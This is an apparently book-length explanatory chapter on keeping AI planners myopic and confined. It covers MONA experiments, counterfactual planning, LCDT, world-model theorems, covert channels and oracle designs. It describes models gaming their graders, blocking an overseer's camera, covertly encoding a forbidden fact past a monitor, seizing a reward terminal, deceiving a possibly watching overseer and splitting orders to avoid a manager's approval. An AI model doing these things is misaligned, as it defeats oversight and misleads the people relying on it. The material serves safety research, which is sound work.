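The first experiment gave a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a short programming problem to solve in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases, each pairing an input with the correct output, and then wrote the program. A separate copy of the model, which did not learn, graded the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the program was the fraction of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The model could therefore cheat by writing tests that were correct but far too easy.

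The researchers used the same rewards for ordinary training and MONA, which differed only in whether the reward for the program also counted toward the choice of tests. The reward for writing tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the program. Suppose two sets of ten tests are both correct, and the model's program would pass six of the varied tests and all of the easy ones. Ignoring the length penalty, ordinary training credits the varied tests with $0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7$ and the easy tests with $0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1$, while MONA credits each set with 0.1.

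The results followed this pattern across ten training runs of each method. After about 500 training steps, the model under ordinary reinforcement learning was heavily hacking its reward. When asked to sort a list, it wrote a program that returned its input unchanged and repeated the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Later it settled on programs that returned a constant. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on good tests the researchers had held back. The MONA model earned a lower measured reward but did better on the held-back tests. For the sorting problem, it called Python's built-in sorting function.

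A sign of the hack appeared in the models' tests before it showed in the reward curves. One problem asked for a program that capitalises the first and last letter of every word. Partway through training, the ordinary model tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences, single letters and a string of spaces.

This is good evidence that the path of the reward matters, because the grader did not account for coverage in either condition. It is weaker evidence that MONA teaches a model to test well. In the worked example, MONA scores varied and easy tests equally, so the variety must come largely from habits the model already had. This grader would not have corrected a model that already tended to write trivial tests.

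The setting was also somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer and write an incorrect solution, which left room for training to improve it. Without that instruction, the model still learned the hack from ordinary training but learned nothing new from MONA training.

### Blocking the camera

The second experiment, Camera Dropbox, uses a small grid, four squares by four in most runs. An agent can push two boxes, and the bottom left corner has a hole. A camera at the other end of the row watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole. But the agent earns 1 for every box, so it can earn more by first pushing a box in front of the camera and then dropping both into the hole. Each step reduces the reward by 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps.

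Suppose the intended route takes 10 steps and the hack takes 25. These lengths are illustrative. The totals are

$$1 - 10(0.01) = 0.90, \qquad 2 - 25(0.01) = 1.75$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning strongly favours the hack. The reward for a second box would offset the penalty for up to 100 extra steps, but an episode allows only 50, so the step penalty can never cancel the gain from the hack.

Under MONA, each possible first move is scored by its immediate reward plus approval, and the 1.75 is not counted. Moving toward the camera and moving toward the hole both bring an immediate reward of −0.01, so the choice depends on approval. The researchers solved the intended task exactly and set approval to the reward the intended policy could still collect from each state. Moving toward the hole leaves nine steps, which are worth $1 - 0.09 = 0.91$, while moving toward the camera leaves eleven,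 worth 0.89. The scores are therefore $0.90$ and $0.88$, and the agent moves toward the hole.

An agent that exactly optimised for one step did not learn the hack, while versions with longer horizons did. Trained neural networks showed the same contrast, averaged over ten runs of each method. The researchers also started MONA training from a network that always blocked the camera, and the network unlearned this in roughly the time it took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. This shows that MONA can remove the hack after an agent has learned it, as well as keep an agent from finding it.

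With random noise added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task reliably, but a longer horizon also made hacking more likely. There was often a range of horizons in which the agent did the task properly, and this range widened when blocking the camera required more boxes. But finding the range required knowing what the hack was. Someone building a planner for a real clinic would have to guess how long the shortest serious hack might be and keep the horizon well below that.

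### Replacing the perfect overseer

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a complete solution to the task the designers wanted done, and few overseers have such a solution. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests replacing it with a learned overseer. Heath trained two simple statistical models on examples of the agent's behaviour, one to predict the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of a hack. The difference between the two predictions served as approval.

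| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original researchers released, and the third from Heath's own experiment. The learned overseer prevented hacking, but the agent did what its designers wanted only about one time in eight.

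The results are not directly comparable because the original runs had about a million training steps, while the best run with a learned overseer had 1,536. Heath also ran most configurations only once, so chance could have affected the results considerably. Heath notes that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. With more training, the agent might have learned the task or learned to block the camera.

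The overseer's training examples also showed it which behaviour counted as a hack, an advantage that MONA is meant to do without. This is a small study by one independent researcher and has not been peer reviewed. It makes clear that the near-perfect result in Camera Dropbox depends on near-perfect foresight from the overseer, but it doesn't show that learned approval is safe or that the 88-point loss in intended behaviour is permanent. How much is lost with ordinary foresight has still not been measured.

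### Short-sighted training and short-sighted reasoning

Even before MONA, people disagreed about whether the benefits of this kind of training outweigh its drawbacks. One AI safety researcher argued against it because myopic training, in which each action earns feedback only for itself, need not produce myopic reasoning, in which the system doesn't consider later consequences when it chooses. For example, a language model learns by predicting one fragment of text at a time, yet it writes coherent paragraphs.

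The critic's argument begins with someone who knows the perfect reward for a task. The best feedback that person can give on a single action is its full long-run value, including everything it leads to. A network that predicts this feedback well has probably learned to work out long-run consequences, just as it would have under ordinary training. The critic added that any step-by-step score $M(s,a)$ is also the optimal long-run value for some ordinary reward, namely

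$$r(s,a) = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. In the Camera Dropbox example, with $\gamma = 1$, the move toward the hole scores 0.90 and the best score from the next state is 0.91. The difference is −0.01, which is exactly the cost of a step. If good approval and good reward contain the same information, the critic saw little reason to make people produce approval, which is harder because they have to predict what each action will lead to.

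A defender of myopic training accepted that it is unlikely to produce myopic reasoning, but thought the critic had overlooked what happens when the feedback is slightly wrong. Small errors in a reward can make a catastrophic plan the best one available, whereas small errors in approval are unlikely to. His example was a boat in a racing game that learned to go round in circles collecting points, which a person judging each action would not have approved. He also questioned why anyone would want to convert approval into a reward, since approval already shows which actions deserve credit and the learner would have to work that out again after the conversion.

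Camera Dropbox shows why the two kinds of error differ. The designers' reward has a single flaw: it rewards the agent for a second box that they don't want. That is enough to make a 25-step plan to disable a camera worth almost twice as much as the intended route. Suppose instead that the reward is right, but the overseer rates the first square on the way to the camera 0.03 too highly. The agent steps toward the camera because 0.91 is higher than 0.90, and the correct approvals then send it back. It may go back and forth until its 50 steps run out, which is useless but leaves the camera working. The agent would complete the whole hack only if the overseer made errors in the same direction at one step after another.

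Errors can line up in this way if they have a common cause. The critic imagined a supervisor who approves of actions to the extent that they lead to more berries. Gaining power often leads to more berries, so a supervisor who predicted accurately would reward the agent for seeking power. The defender answered that a supervisor who saw the agent trying to take over the world would disapprove. The critic replied that a supervisor who notices this could just as well penalise it through an ordinary reward. Another participant thought many separate judgements would have to fit together to produce a dangerous policy. The critic didn't accept that they were separate, since the supervisor makes all of them with the same goal in mind.

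The test-writing experiment supports the defender. The grader made the same mistake under both methods, but it led to a hack only under the method that passed later reward back to earlier steps. So short-sighted training can make the same imperfect supervision safer. But the critic is right that this advantage disappears if the supervisor watches a whole sequence before approving each part of it. If ten actions together mislead the supervisor about the result, all ten get approved. MONA's ban on using observed outcomes prevents this, though it also denies the supervisor information that would often be useful.

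The MONA experiments measure behaviour, so they don't establish what a trained network is reasoning about. The difference between behaviour and reasoning matters less for a hand-written planner, because its search maximises whatever score the engineers wrote. If that score counts only what happens before the call ends, the search has no objective beyond the call. When the planner is itself a network, the same score limits only what training encourages.

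### What can still go wrong within one step

A network may have goals that came from other training. *MONA* acknowledges that if developers succeed in giving a model a lasting "character", the model may pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. The clinic's planner, for example, might be a language model that had already learned to value low spending in general. Training it afterward with query-scoped rewards would give it no new reason to favour the supplier with the later discounts, but would not necessarily remove the reason it already had.

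MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacks that fit inside a single step. In the test-writing experiment, a model could look at the tests when writing its program and hard-code the ten expected answers, without preparing anything in advance. A chatbot that agrees with whatever its user believes is also hacking its reward in one step. *MONA* therefore recommends combining the method with better oversight of individual actions, and keeping each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

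An internal planner's natural step is a call, but one call can contain far more than another. An order for 400 boxes of gloves is one step, and so is a proposal to install a program that buys gloves all year. The clinic could cap the length of an order, or have the planner submit such a program one function at a time. But smaller pieces help only if the overseer can still tell from them what the whole will do.

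Finally, under the theorem in *MONA*, the agent still has an incentive to control the approval. If the manager rates each of the clinic planner's proposals before any order goes out, the planner can raise its score within a single call by giving a flattering description of a supplier, just as it can by finding a lower price. How much it can gain this way depends on how well its world model predicts the manager.

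## Can a restricted world model keep the planner from planning around people?

Designers can restrict the world model $M$ so that the planner either cannot predict what pleases the clinic's manager or gains nothing from predicting it. They can alter the model so that influencing people brings no gain, have the planner assume that nobody reacts to its choices, or leave people out of the model altogether. The search can stay as strong as before, because these restrictions change which actions it rates highly.

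### Planning in an altered world

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, distinguishes the real world, where an agent acts, from its *planning world*, the model it uses to work out its best action. An ordinary agent makes its planning world as accurate as it can. A counterfactual planner chooses its action using a planning world that its designers have deliberately made inaccurate in some respect, then takes that action in the real world.

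His main example is an agent with an input terminal, which people use to replace the agent's reward function when they find a mistake. The function in the terminal at each step determines that step's reward. Suppose the current function counts new paperclips, and the agent can either make ten paperclips or make none and type in a function that assigns a reward of $10^{10000}$ to anything that happens.

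An agent with an accurate model seizes the terminal. It also has a reason to fight anyone who tries to stop it, since even a 1% chance of the reward from controlling the terminal outweighs the reward for making any number of paperclips.

Holtman's safer agent plans in a world where the function currently in the terminal scores every future step. The terminal can still change in this world, but the change no longer affects any reward. The table gives each option's value over two steps, where $\gamma$ is the discount on the second step and the agent can expect ten paperclips from that step under the original function.

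| Option | Accurate model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | $10 + 10\gamma$ | $10 + 10\gamma$ |
| Seize the terminal | $10^{10000}\gamma$ | $10\gamma$ |

People can still correct this agent. If they type in a better function, the agent reads it at the next step and plans with it from then on.

The clinic could use the same method for its €5,000 rule. Suppose the planner draws up a year of orders, and every purchase above the limit takes an extra day. With an accurate model, the planner might score better by first persuading the manager to raise the limit to €50,000. To prevent this, the designers can fix the limit in the planner's model at today's value, whatever the planner does. The planner may still be able to work out how to persuade the manager, but persuading them would not improve its plan's score. In the causal diagrams described earlier, the designers have cut the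 path from the proposal through the limit to the score, but only in the planner's model, so they don't have to change how the clinic works.

An edit like this protects only what it covers. Holtman notes that the terminal is also a physical object, which the agent could melt down for paperclips. He suggests putting it far from the factory and keeping cheaper scrap metal nearby. Similarly, a planner with a fixed limit in its model could still gain by persuading the manager to approve individual orders.

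People also remain useful to an agent that has no direct interest in its controls. Holtman describes an emergency stop button that has no effect in the planning world, so the agent gains nothing directly by protecting the button. But if the agent can predict people well, it may find that threatening them would get it more paperclips, and that the threats would work better if it first blocked access to the button.

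### Assuming that nobody reacts

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Hubinger and Shimi, 2021) proposes a single edit to the planner's world model that is meant to cover every person at once. It starts from causal decision theory, which chooses the action with the best expected effects. Before choosing, the "lonely" version (LCDT) cuts the last link in every causal path from the agent's decision to any other agent's decision, including the agent's own later decisions. The planner still has expectations about what others will do, but it treats their decisions as unaffected by its choice.

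In this example, the €5,800 glove order has the same chances of consent as before, and success counts as 1 and failure as 0. The LCDT planner assigns a fixed probability of one half to the manager saying yes.

| Proposal | Expected score, accurate model | Expected score, LCDT |
|---|---|---|
| One order, average request | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One order, most persuasive request | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| One order, no request sent | 0 | 0.50 |
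| Two orders of €2,900 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under LCDT, the planner has no reason to search for persuasive wording, but it also has no reason to send a request at all. This is the main loss of capability. Hubinger and Shimi acknowledge that such an agent couldn't even ask a person to open a door. The same problem arises if the manager rates the planner's proposals. The planner would treat the rating as fixed, so it would not expect flattery or a lower price to improve the rating. An automatic scoring formula would avoid this problem, because the planner would not treat the formula as an agent.

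The last row is a more serious problem for the clinic. Splitting the order gets gloves onto the shelf without depending on the manager's decision, so LCDT doesn't prevent it. The planner no longer has a reason to influence the manager, but it still has a reason to avoid asking. A critic of LCDT made the same point with the example of an agent that believes it can't affect which of two buttons you press, but can still rewire them so that either one does what it wants. One defender replied that the agent would have no reason to hide the rewiring. That reply is useful if an outer policy checks proposals, because the two orders would appear openly in the plan.

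### Is LCDT myopic?

Hubinger and Shimi call LCDT the first truly myopic decision theory. One reader found "myopic" misleading, since the agent can still plan for distant effects as long as no other agent's decision lies on the path to them. The reader preferred "selective myopia" and "agent myopia" but found them misleading too. The reader is right under the earlier definition of *myopic*, which concerns reward, because LCDT changes what the planner predicts about other agents, and the planner's objective can extend as far ahead as before.

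How far ahead the agent plans in practice depends on what it expects to do later, because it treats its own later decisions as fixed too. It has no reason to begin a paperclip factory if it expects to do nothing after the present step, but it may lay the first brick if it expects to keep building. Hubinger and Shimi leave open how to set this expectation. A designer who wants a planner for long tasks would probably have to make the agent expect to continue its work, which allows long-term plans again.

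LCDT was aimed at deception more than at long horizons. In one of its test problems, an agent can't tell whether an overseer is watching. Defecting earns 1 and ends the run if the overseer is there, and earns 4 if not. An agent that accounts for the overseer can do better by sometimes cooperating, so that it survives to defect unobserved. An LCDT agent assumes that its choice can't affect the overseer, so it always defects, and its developers find out during training.

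Critics replied that an agent ignoring its effects on others would do them enormous harm for a tiny gain. It might also delete itself to free disk space, because it assumes its future self will produce the same output regardless. A defender accepted this, reasoning that developers would see the behaviour in training and correct it. The defenders mainly had in mind an agent that imitates a careful human reasoner and so would not need to influence anyone. The critics doubted this solved the problem. They argued that a detailed imitation of a person would probably contain parts that count as agents, so the LCDT agent would misjudge the effect of adjusting its simulation.

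LCDT also depends on someone labelling the agents in the model. Hubinger and Shimi warn that its guarantees no longer hold if the model represents a person as a collection of parts, none of which counts as an agent. If the clinic's planner misclassifies the manager's review as a shipping delay, as it did earlier, LCDT cuts no links to it, because a shipping delay is not an agent.

### Leaving people out altogether

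A designer can also give the planner a model that contains no minds, or one that covers only one domain at a time. One call might receive supplier prices and delivery times, and another the cleaning schedule, so that neither call could use one domain to gain leverage over the other. Proposed principles for AI systems with limited tasks include both restrictions.

Restricting a world model is easiest when people can read it. Holtman imagines a planning world that begins as a list of physical objects, each with its position and motion, so that designers can add or delete entries before planning starts. He suggests deleting some of people's weapons. The agent then can't plan around those weapons, so people are more likely to win if it starts a fight. Giving people extra weapons in the planning world might deter most agents from fighting, but Holtman thinks it could make his terminal agent more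 dangerous. In simulations of a similar agent, people in the planning world attacked it because their terminal didn't work, and this changed how the agent behaved outside the planning world.

Leaving the manager out of the planner's model differs from making the planner indifferent to the manager. A planner whose model contains no people can't plan to influence them, but it also can't consider how its plans affect them. It might propose the cheapest delivery slot, at three in the morning, without considering that someone has to get up and sign for it. The planner is also useless for tasks about people, such as writing the staff rota. The outer policy would have to catch the night delivery and handle the rota some other way.

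### What a competent planner has to know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on how much designers can withhold before the planner stops being useful. It considers an agent whose goals are made of sub-goals that it must achieve in order. For every goal with up to $n$ sub-goals, the agent's probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the highest achievable, where $n$ is called the *depth* and $\delta$ the failure rate.

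Let $P_{ss'}(a)$ be the true probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ an estimate worked out from the agent's choices alone. Theorem 1 states that for $n>1$ one can always find an estimate with

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, depth 11 gives

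$$\sqrt{\frac{2(0.5)(0.5)}{10(0.9)}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{9}} \approx 0.24$$

At depth 101, the denominator is 90 and the bound falls to about 0.07. So an agent that reliably achieves longer goals must have learned the probabilities more accurately. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 has a bound of about 0.07 at depth 1,001.

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose a supplier delivers the next day with some unknown probability. A tester tells the agent to place 100 orders and offers two ways to succeed. The agent can press button A first and then have at most $k$ orders arrive the next day, or press button B first and have more than $k$ arrive. A competent agent presses B when $k$ is low and A when $k$ is high. If it switches at around $k=70$, the tester can infer that the probability is about 0.7 without looking inside the agent.

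Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the method on agents they trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every goal depth they tested, the agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error in the recovered model was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and fixed transition probabilities. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and doesn't choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to partially observed environments and, if $\delta$ is below 0.5, to agents that choose at random. Randomising makes the recovered model less accurate, but the agent still needs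 one. For a transition probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and depth 201, randomising raises the error bound from about 0.05 to about 0.08.

Theorem 2 covers myopic agents, which look only one action ahead. Such an agent can be optimal for every goal that it must reach immediately after its first action, and its choices may still put no useful limits on the transition probabilities. Nobody can recover a model from such a policy, because the same policy would be optimal whatever the value of the probability being estimated. A myopic agent may still have a model, but it doesn't need one. A call that plans a year of glove orders has many steps, so it isn't myopic in this sense, and Theorem 1 can apply to it even if its objective is query-scoped.

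### Which facts designers can withhold

Theorem 1 applies only to the environment in which the agent is competent. A planner that reliably manages long sequences of glove orders must have learned how suppliers and stock behave, but it needn't know about the cleaning schedule or biology. So a planner restricted to one domain could plausibly still be very good within it.

Whether the manager can be left out of the planner's environment depends on where the planner's task ends. If the planner returns an order and the outer policy handles consent, the environment can consist of suppliers, shelves and delivery times. But if the planner has to carry an order through to delivery, it must also reach a state where the order is approved. By Theorem 1, a planner that does this reliably over long sequences has learned how likely each available action is to win approval. Designers can therefore reduce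 what the planner has to know about people by limiting how it can act on them. A planner that can write a thousand different requests needs a probability for each, while one that can send only a fixed form needs a single probability, which reveals little about how to persuade anyone.

Rare events are easier to withhold. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a delivery goes to the wrong building. For a failure rate of 0.1, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.015. This is larger than the probability of a wrong delivery, so a planner could meet the standard without having learned that such mistakes happen.

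Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem shows only that the model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also suggest that people could extract the model and check it for safety. For the clinic, the either-or method suggests a way to test a restriction. If a planner that supposedly has no information about the manager switches buttons at the right point for the manager's approvals, the restriction has failed. If it doesn't switch at that point, that is weaker evidence that the restriction works, because a planner can have the information and still do badly on the test.

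### Working out what was withheld

A capable planner may also reconstruct facts that its designers removed. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether language models could do this. Five large cities were given meaningless names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and ten copies of GPT-3.5 were trained to predict how far each city was from known places at least 2,000 kilometres away. No training document identified the cities. When asked what country City 50337 was in, or what people ate there, the models answered correctly more often than the comparison baseline, without writing out any reasoning.

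In other tests, models trained only on single coin flips could report a coin's bias, and models trained on a function's inputs and outputs could sometimes write down its definition. The results were unreliable, and the models never learned some of the functions. Each city had about 5,000 training examples, far more focused evidence than a clinic's records would contain about one manager. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks the researchers gave to both, and newer models are much more capable than either.

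The same models did worse when the researchers put up to 200 examples in the prompt instead of training on them. This may be only limited reassurance about a planner whose weights no longer change, because the researchers didn't let the models reason step by step about those examples, and a planner might well do that.

A planner can also infer withheld facts by combining sources that each look harmless. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies how language models use facts from training documents to make inferences about examples they see later. A planner built on a language model was probably trained on many descriptions of managers who sign off on large purchases, so it may infer that the "shipping delay" on the clinic's larger orders really comes from a manager's sign-off. A hand-written planner with a few price lists has no such background knowledge, so leaving people out of its world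 model is a much stronger restriction.

Inference matters less for restrictions that don't rely on ignorance. Cohen and colleagues argue that BoMAI is unambitious because of when it expects its reward to stop, however much it knows about the outside world. Holtman's agent can likewise know exactly how its terminal works and still gain nothing by seizing it. Defenders of LCDT made a similar case for their agent, which may know that its actions affect people. When a commentator objected that any agent able to learn a causal model would notice the missing links, they answered that the links are cut after learning and that the agent uses only the cut model when it decides. That works when the planner is a separate search, but it is harder to guarantee for a network that learns and plans with the same weights.

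### When the plan meets the real world

A planner that uses a false model can also propose plans that don't work. Suppose the clinic fixes the limit at €5,000 in the planner's model, but the manager has announced that it will fall to €3,000 on Monday. The planner proposes an order of €4,500 for Tuesday and leaves no time to get consent. The outer policy holds the order back, and the gloves arrive late. By Theorem 1, designers can't avoid such failures entirely. To succeed reliably at long goals involving changes to the limit, a planner would have to follow the true probabilities of those changes.

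This failure is a nuisance, but other false models can lead to harmful plans. In the debate over LCDT, a critic imagined an agent that burns someone's kite and still expects the person to fly it. Some participants called such a model incoherent. Holtman replied that a causal model will still produce a score, though the score may be strange. The modelled person would make the movements of flying a kite that no longer existed. An LCDT planner at the clinic might cancel the manager's phone contract to save €20 a month and still expect the manager to take calls from suppliers.

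With a fixed limit, the planner fails to anticipate a change that someone else makes, whereas with LCDT it ignores damage that it causes itself. A stronger search under LCDT is therefore more likely to find gains that depend on that damage. An altered model is safer if its errors don't make harmful actions look better than they are.

Short plans limit the damage from either mistake, because each new call can start from the clinic's current state. If Tuesday's order fails, the outer policy can call the planner again with the new limit. To avoid repeating the mistake, the planner may also need an explanation of why the last proposal failed, which can bring information about the manager's reactions back into its model.

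## Can calls to the planner be kept from passing information to one another?

When the outer policy gives the planner the reason Tuesday's order failed, it carries information from one call to the next. This is useful and probably harmless. But if the planner can use information from earlier calls, its calls may together follow a course of action that was not requested in any query, even if each call's objective ends with that call.

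Suppose one call proposes opening a credit account with a glove supplier, because account holders save €10 on delivery. A month later, another call finds the account in the records and proposes an order on credit, which ships before the manager sees an invoice. Each call proposed the cheapest option for its query, and neither planned for the other. But if training had favoured planners whose calls work well together, the first call might have proposed the account to help later orders and left a note on how to use it.

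Under a query-scoped objective, the planner has no reason to help later calls. An information firewall also keeps it from doing so by letting through only approved information, such as a stock count produced by ordinary code. Each measure gives some protection if the other fails.

### Where information can cross

| Channel | Example at the clinic | How designers can narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | The planner's notes on suppliers | Erase the notes after every call |
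| Text of proposals | A comment on an order, which a later call reads in the order history | Accept only a fixed form, with no comments |
| Changes in the environment | The credit account, or an unusual stock level | Show each call only the facts it needs |
| Later training data | Past proposals that engineers use to train the next version | Keep the planner's own output out of its training data |
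| Shared weights | Habits of writing and reading common to every call | Use different networks for different calls |

Erasing the planner's notes is simple, but hiding changes in the environment is harder, because a planner that didn't know about last week's order would buy the same gloves again. Shared weights also let one call pick up a hint from another that a person would miss, although between training runs they don't record what any particular call did.

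### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973) addressed this difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, which considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to prevent it from passing the data to the program's owner. His first requirement was that the program keep nothing from one call to the next, because otherwise it could store the customer's data and hand it over when its owner called it. He thought most systems of the time made this easy to enforce.

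The other leaks on his list are harder to stop. The program can write a file for its owner to find, or encode data in the bill it sends. If the system stops two programs from opening the same file at once, the program can also signal without writing anything, by holding a file open for a 1 and closing it for a 0. Or it can vary its load on the computer while another program measures the changes in speed. That signal is noisy, but a suitable code will get a message through as long as the load has some effect on the speed.

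Lampson's general remedy is *masking*, in which the caller determines everything the program puts into such channels. For example, the customer would set the bill, and the program's owner could refuse the job. The clinic could mask a good deal this way, for instance by releasing every proposal exactly one minute after the query, however long the search took. But the outer policy can't dictate the proposal itself, because it called the planner to find out what to propose.

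Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. He suggested limiting how much the channels can carry as a less demanding alternative to closing them all. In a 1975 reply, according to Purdue University lecture slides, Steven Lipner concluded that designers can close storage channels and channels such as bills with little overhead, but that closing channels never intended for communication slows the system unreasonably. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the outside evaluator METR.

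The clinic is better off than Lampson's customer in one respect. The customer had to assume that the program's owner wanted the data, but a planner whose objective covers only the current query may have no reason to use an open channel.

### How much a proposal can carry

A choice among $N$ possible messages carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits. If the clinic's order form offers eight suppliers, four pack sizes and eight delivery dates, it allows 256 orders, so each order carries at most eight bits. A planner that fills in one form a day could pass on 2,920 bits in a year, or about 365 characters of plain text. Most of that capacity is needed to specify the order itself. The rest comes from the planner's freedom to choose among orders that are about equally good, which the clinic can reduce by having ordinary code break ties.

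Free text can carry much more hidden information. If a comment has ten places where either of two words would do, the choice of words can carry ten bits beyond the comment's plain meaning, which is enough to pick out one of 1,024 hidden messages.

Answers that are each too short to be dangerous can also be dangerous in combination. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, study oracles, AI systems that can act only by answering questions. One of their designs restricts the oracle to a list of answers too short to contain anything dangerous. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs ten. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half would be on the safe list, but nobody would have vetted the combination. If both oracles benefit from the effect of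 the whole message, each has a reason to supply its half.

Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow the split only if people can check the first half, reward it and shut down the first oracle before they consult the second. They also require each oracle's reward to cover a single answer, since one oracle rewarded over many questions could assemble a dangerous message by itself. At the clinic, this means giving each proposal its final score before making the next call. A glove order is easy to score separately, but a program delivered one function at a time is not, because the worth of each function depends on the others.

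### The loan experiment

*MONA* provides the best test of whether a fact can be kept from passing from one step to another. A language model, again Gemini 1.5 Flash, handles loan applications in two steps. It first summarizes the relevant factors in the application, leaving out the applicant's nationality. It then accepts or rejects the applicant based only on the summary. A separate copy of the model, which does not learn, reads each summary and deducts reward for any mention of nationality or allusion to it.

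The researchers generated the applications so that nationality would be worth knowing. They labelled an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then flipped 30% of the labels at random. Finally, they made every applicant labelled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labelled "reject" English. Cash flow therefore predicts the right answer 70% of the time, and nationality predicts it 100% of the time. A right decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without nationality is

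$$0.7(1) + 0.3(-1) = 0.4$$

With nationality, a model can score 1. Any average well above 0.4 means that the fact got through.

The researchers trained the model five times with ordinary reinforcement learning and five times with MONA, under which the reward for the decision did not count toward the summary. The score ended well above 0.4 with ordinary training and at roughly 0.4 with MONA. The monitor deducted less than 0.002 out of a possible 1 under either method.

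To check that nationality was responsible, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, which left the right answer the same. The ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, so its decisions did depend on nationality, although its summaries never mentioned it. The change made almost no difference to the MONA model.

The second step makes a yes-or-no decision, so one hidden bit is enough to determine it. Any free text, including a summary of several sentences, can carry far more. A monitor would have to catch every difference in wording that could convey that bit, and this one checked only for nationality.

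One experiment suggests that the monitor did not teach the model to hide what it was doing. The researchers had accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that mentioning nationality earned reward, yet the ordinarily trained model still left nationality out of the summary and passed it on covertly. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began. The experiment does show that a channel can pass information covertly without the monitor detecting it, and that this happens when the reward for reading a message also trains the writing of it.

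The researchers also gave the summaries to a frozen model, whose weights no longer change. Early in ordinary training, the frozen model made nearly as good decisions from the summaries as the model in training. Later it fell well behind, because the two steps had developed a signal that only a model trained to read it could fully use. For the clinic, using different networks for different calls may therefore stop a private code, but not a hint that any similar network would act on.

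The leak returned under MONA when the researchers changed the source of approval. They had a frozen model make the loan decision from each summary, and used the reward for that decision as approval for the summary. The model in training had nothing to gain from its own second step, but it could gain by steering the frozen model, and it quickly learned to do that. Changing the applicant's nationality once again changed the decisions.

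In the experiment, leaking one bit could raise the score from 0.4 to 1. That is an unusually large reward, so the result is weak evidence of how often training would produce leaks for small gains. MONA removed the incentive to use the channel but did not reduce how much information it could carry. A fixed order form would restrict even a planner that had learned to pass hints in earlier training.

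### Traces in the environment

A call can also affect later calls by changing the situation in which they are made. Krueger and colleagues use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for cases in which an algorithm's own behaviour changes the inputs it later receives. This is often desirable, as when a good collision alarm leads to fewer collisions. But a news service scored on how well it predicts readers' clicks can raise its score by making readers more predictable.

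In one of their tests, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did in the round before:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always costs half a point now and adds a full point to the next round. The learner optimises only for the current round, so it should always defect, even though this earns −0.5 a round and constant cooperation would earn 0. Under ordinary training, learners almost always defected. When the researchers added the outer loop described earlier, which replaces the worst learners with copies of the best, many learners cooperated. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made cooperation more common. Only the state left by the last choice passed from one round to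 the next, as the learners had no notes and sent no messages.

Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping* as a remedy, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. By the time a learner's cooperation produces a benefit, that learner has moved to another copy, and a different learner collects the benefit. Context swapping reduced cooperation almost to its level under ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with replacement after every round, in which the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

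Context swapping did not solve the problem in a more realistic simulation, where a program recommended news articles to users. The users became more interested in whatever topic they saw and used the service less if the top article didn't suit them. Adding the outer loop made the program more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. This faster change appeared only among programs with accuracy above 60%, so a weak planner may pass a test of this kind that a stronger one would fail.

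A chain of clinics could try the same remedy by moving its planners between branches, so that the planner that opens a credit account is never the one that uses it. The method assumes that the copies of the environment, here the branches, don't influence one another, which would be false if they shared a supplier or a head office.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

Suppose the clinic makes a separate call to forecast how many gloves it will use next month. If staff read that a shortage is coming, they may hoard gloves and cause one. A forecaster scored on accuracy could then score well by choosing a self-fulfilling forecast, and later calls would produce plans based on the result.

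Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the *counterfactual oracle* to prevent this. Occasionally, at random, an erasure event $E$ hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the true value $F$, compares it with the answer $o$ and pays a reward. At all other times the oracle earns nothing and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. Its reward is

$$R = I_E\,S(F,o)$$

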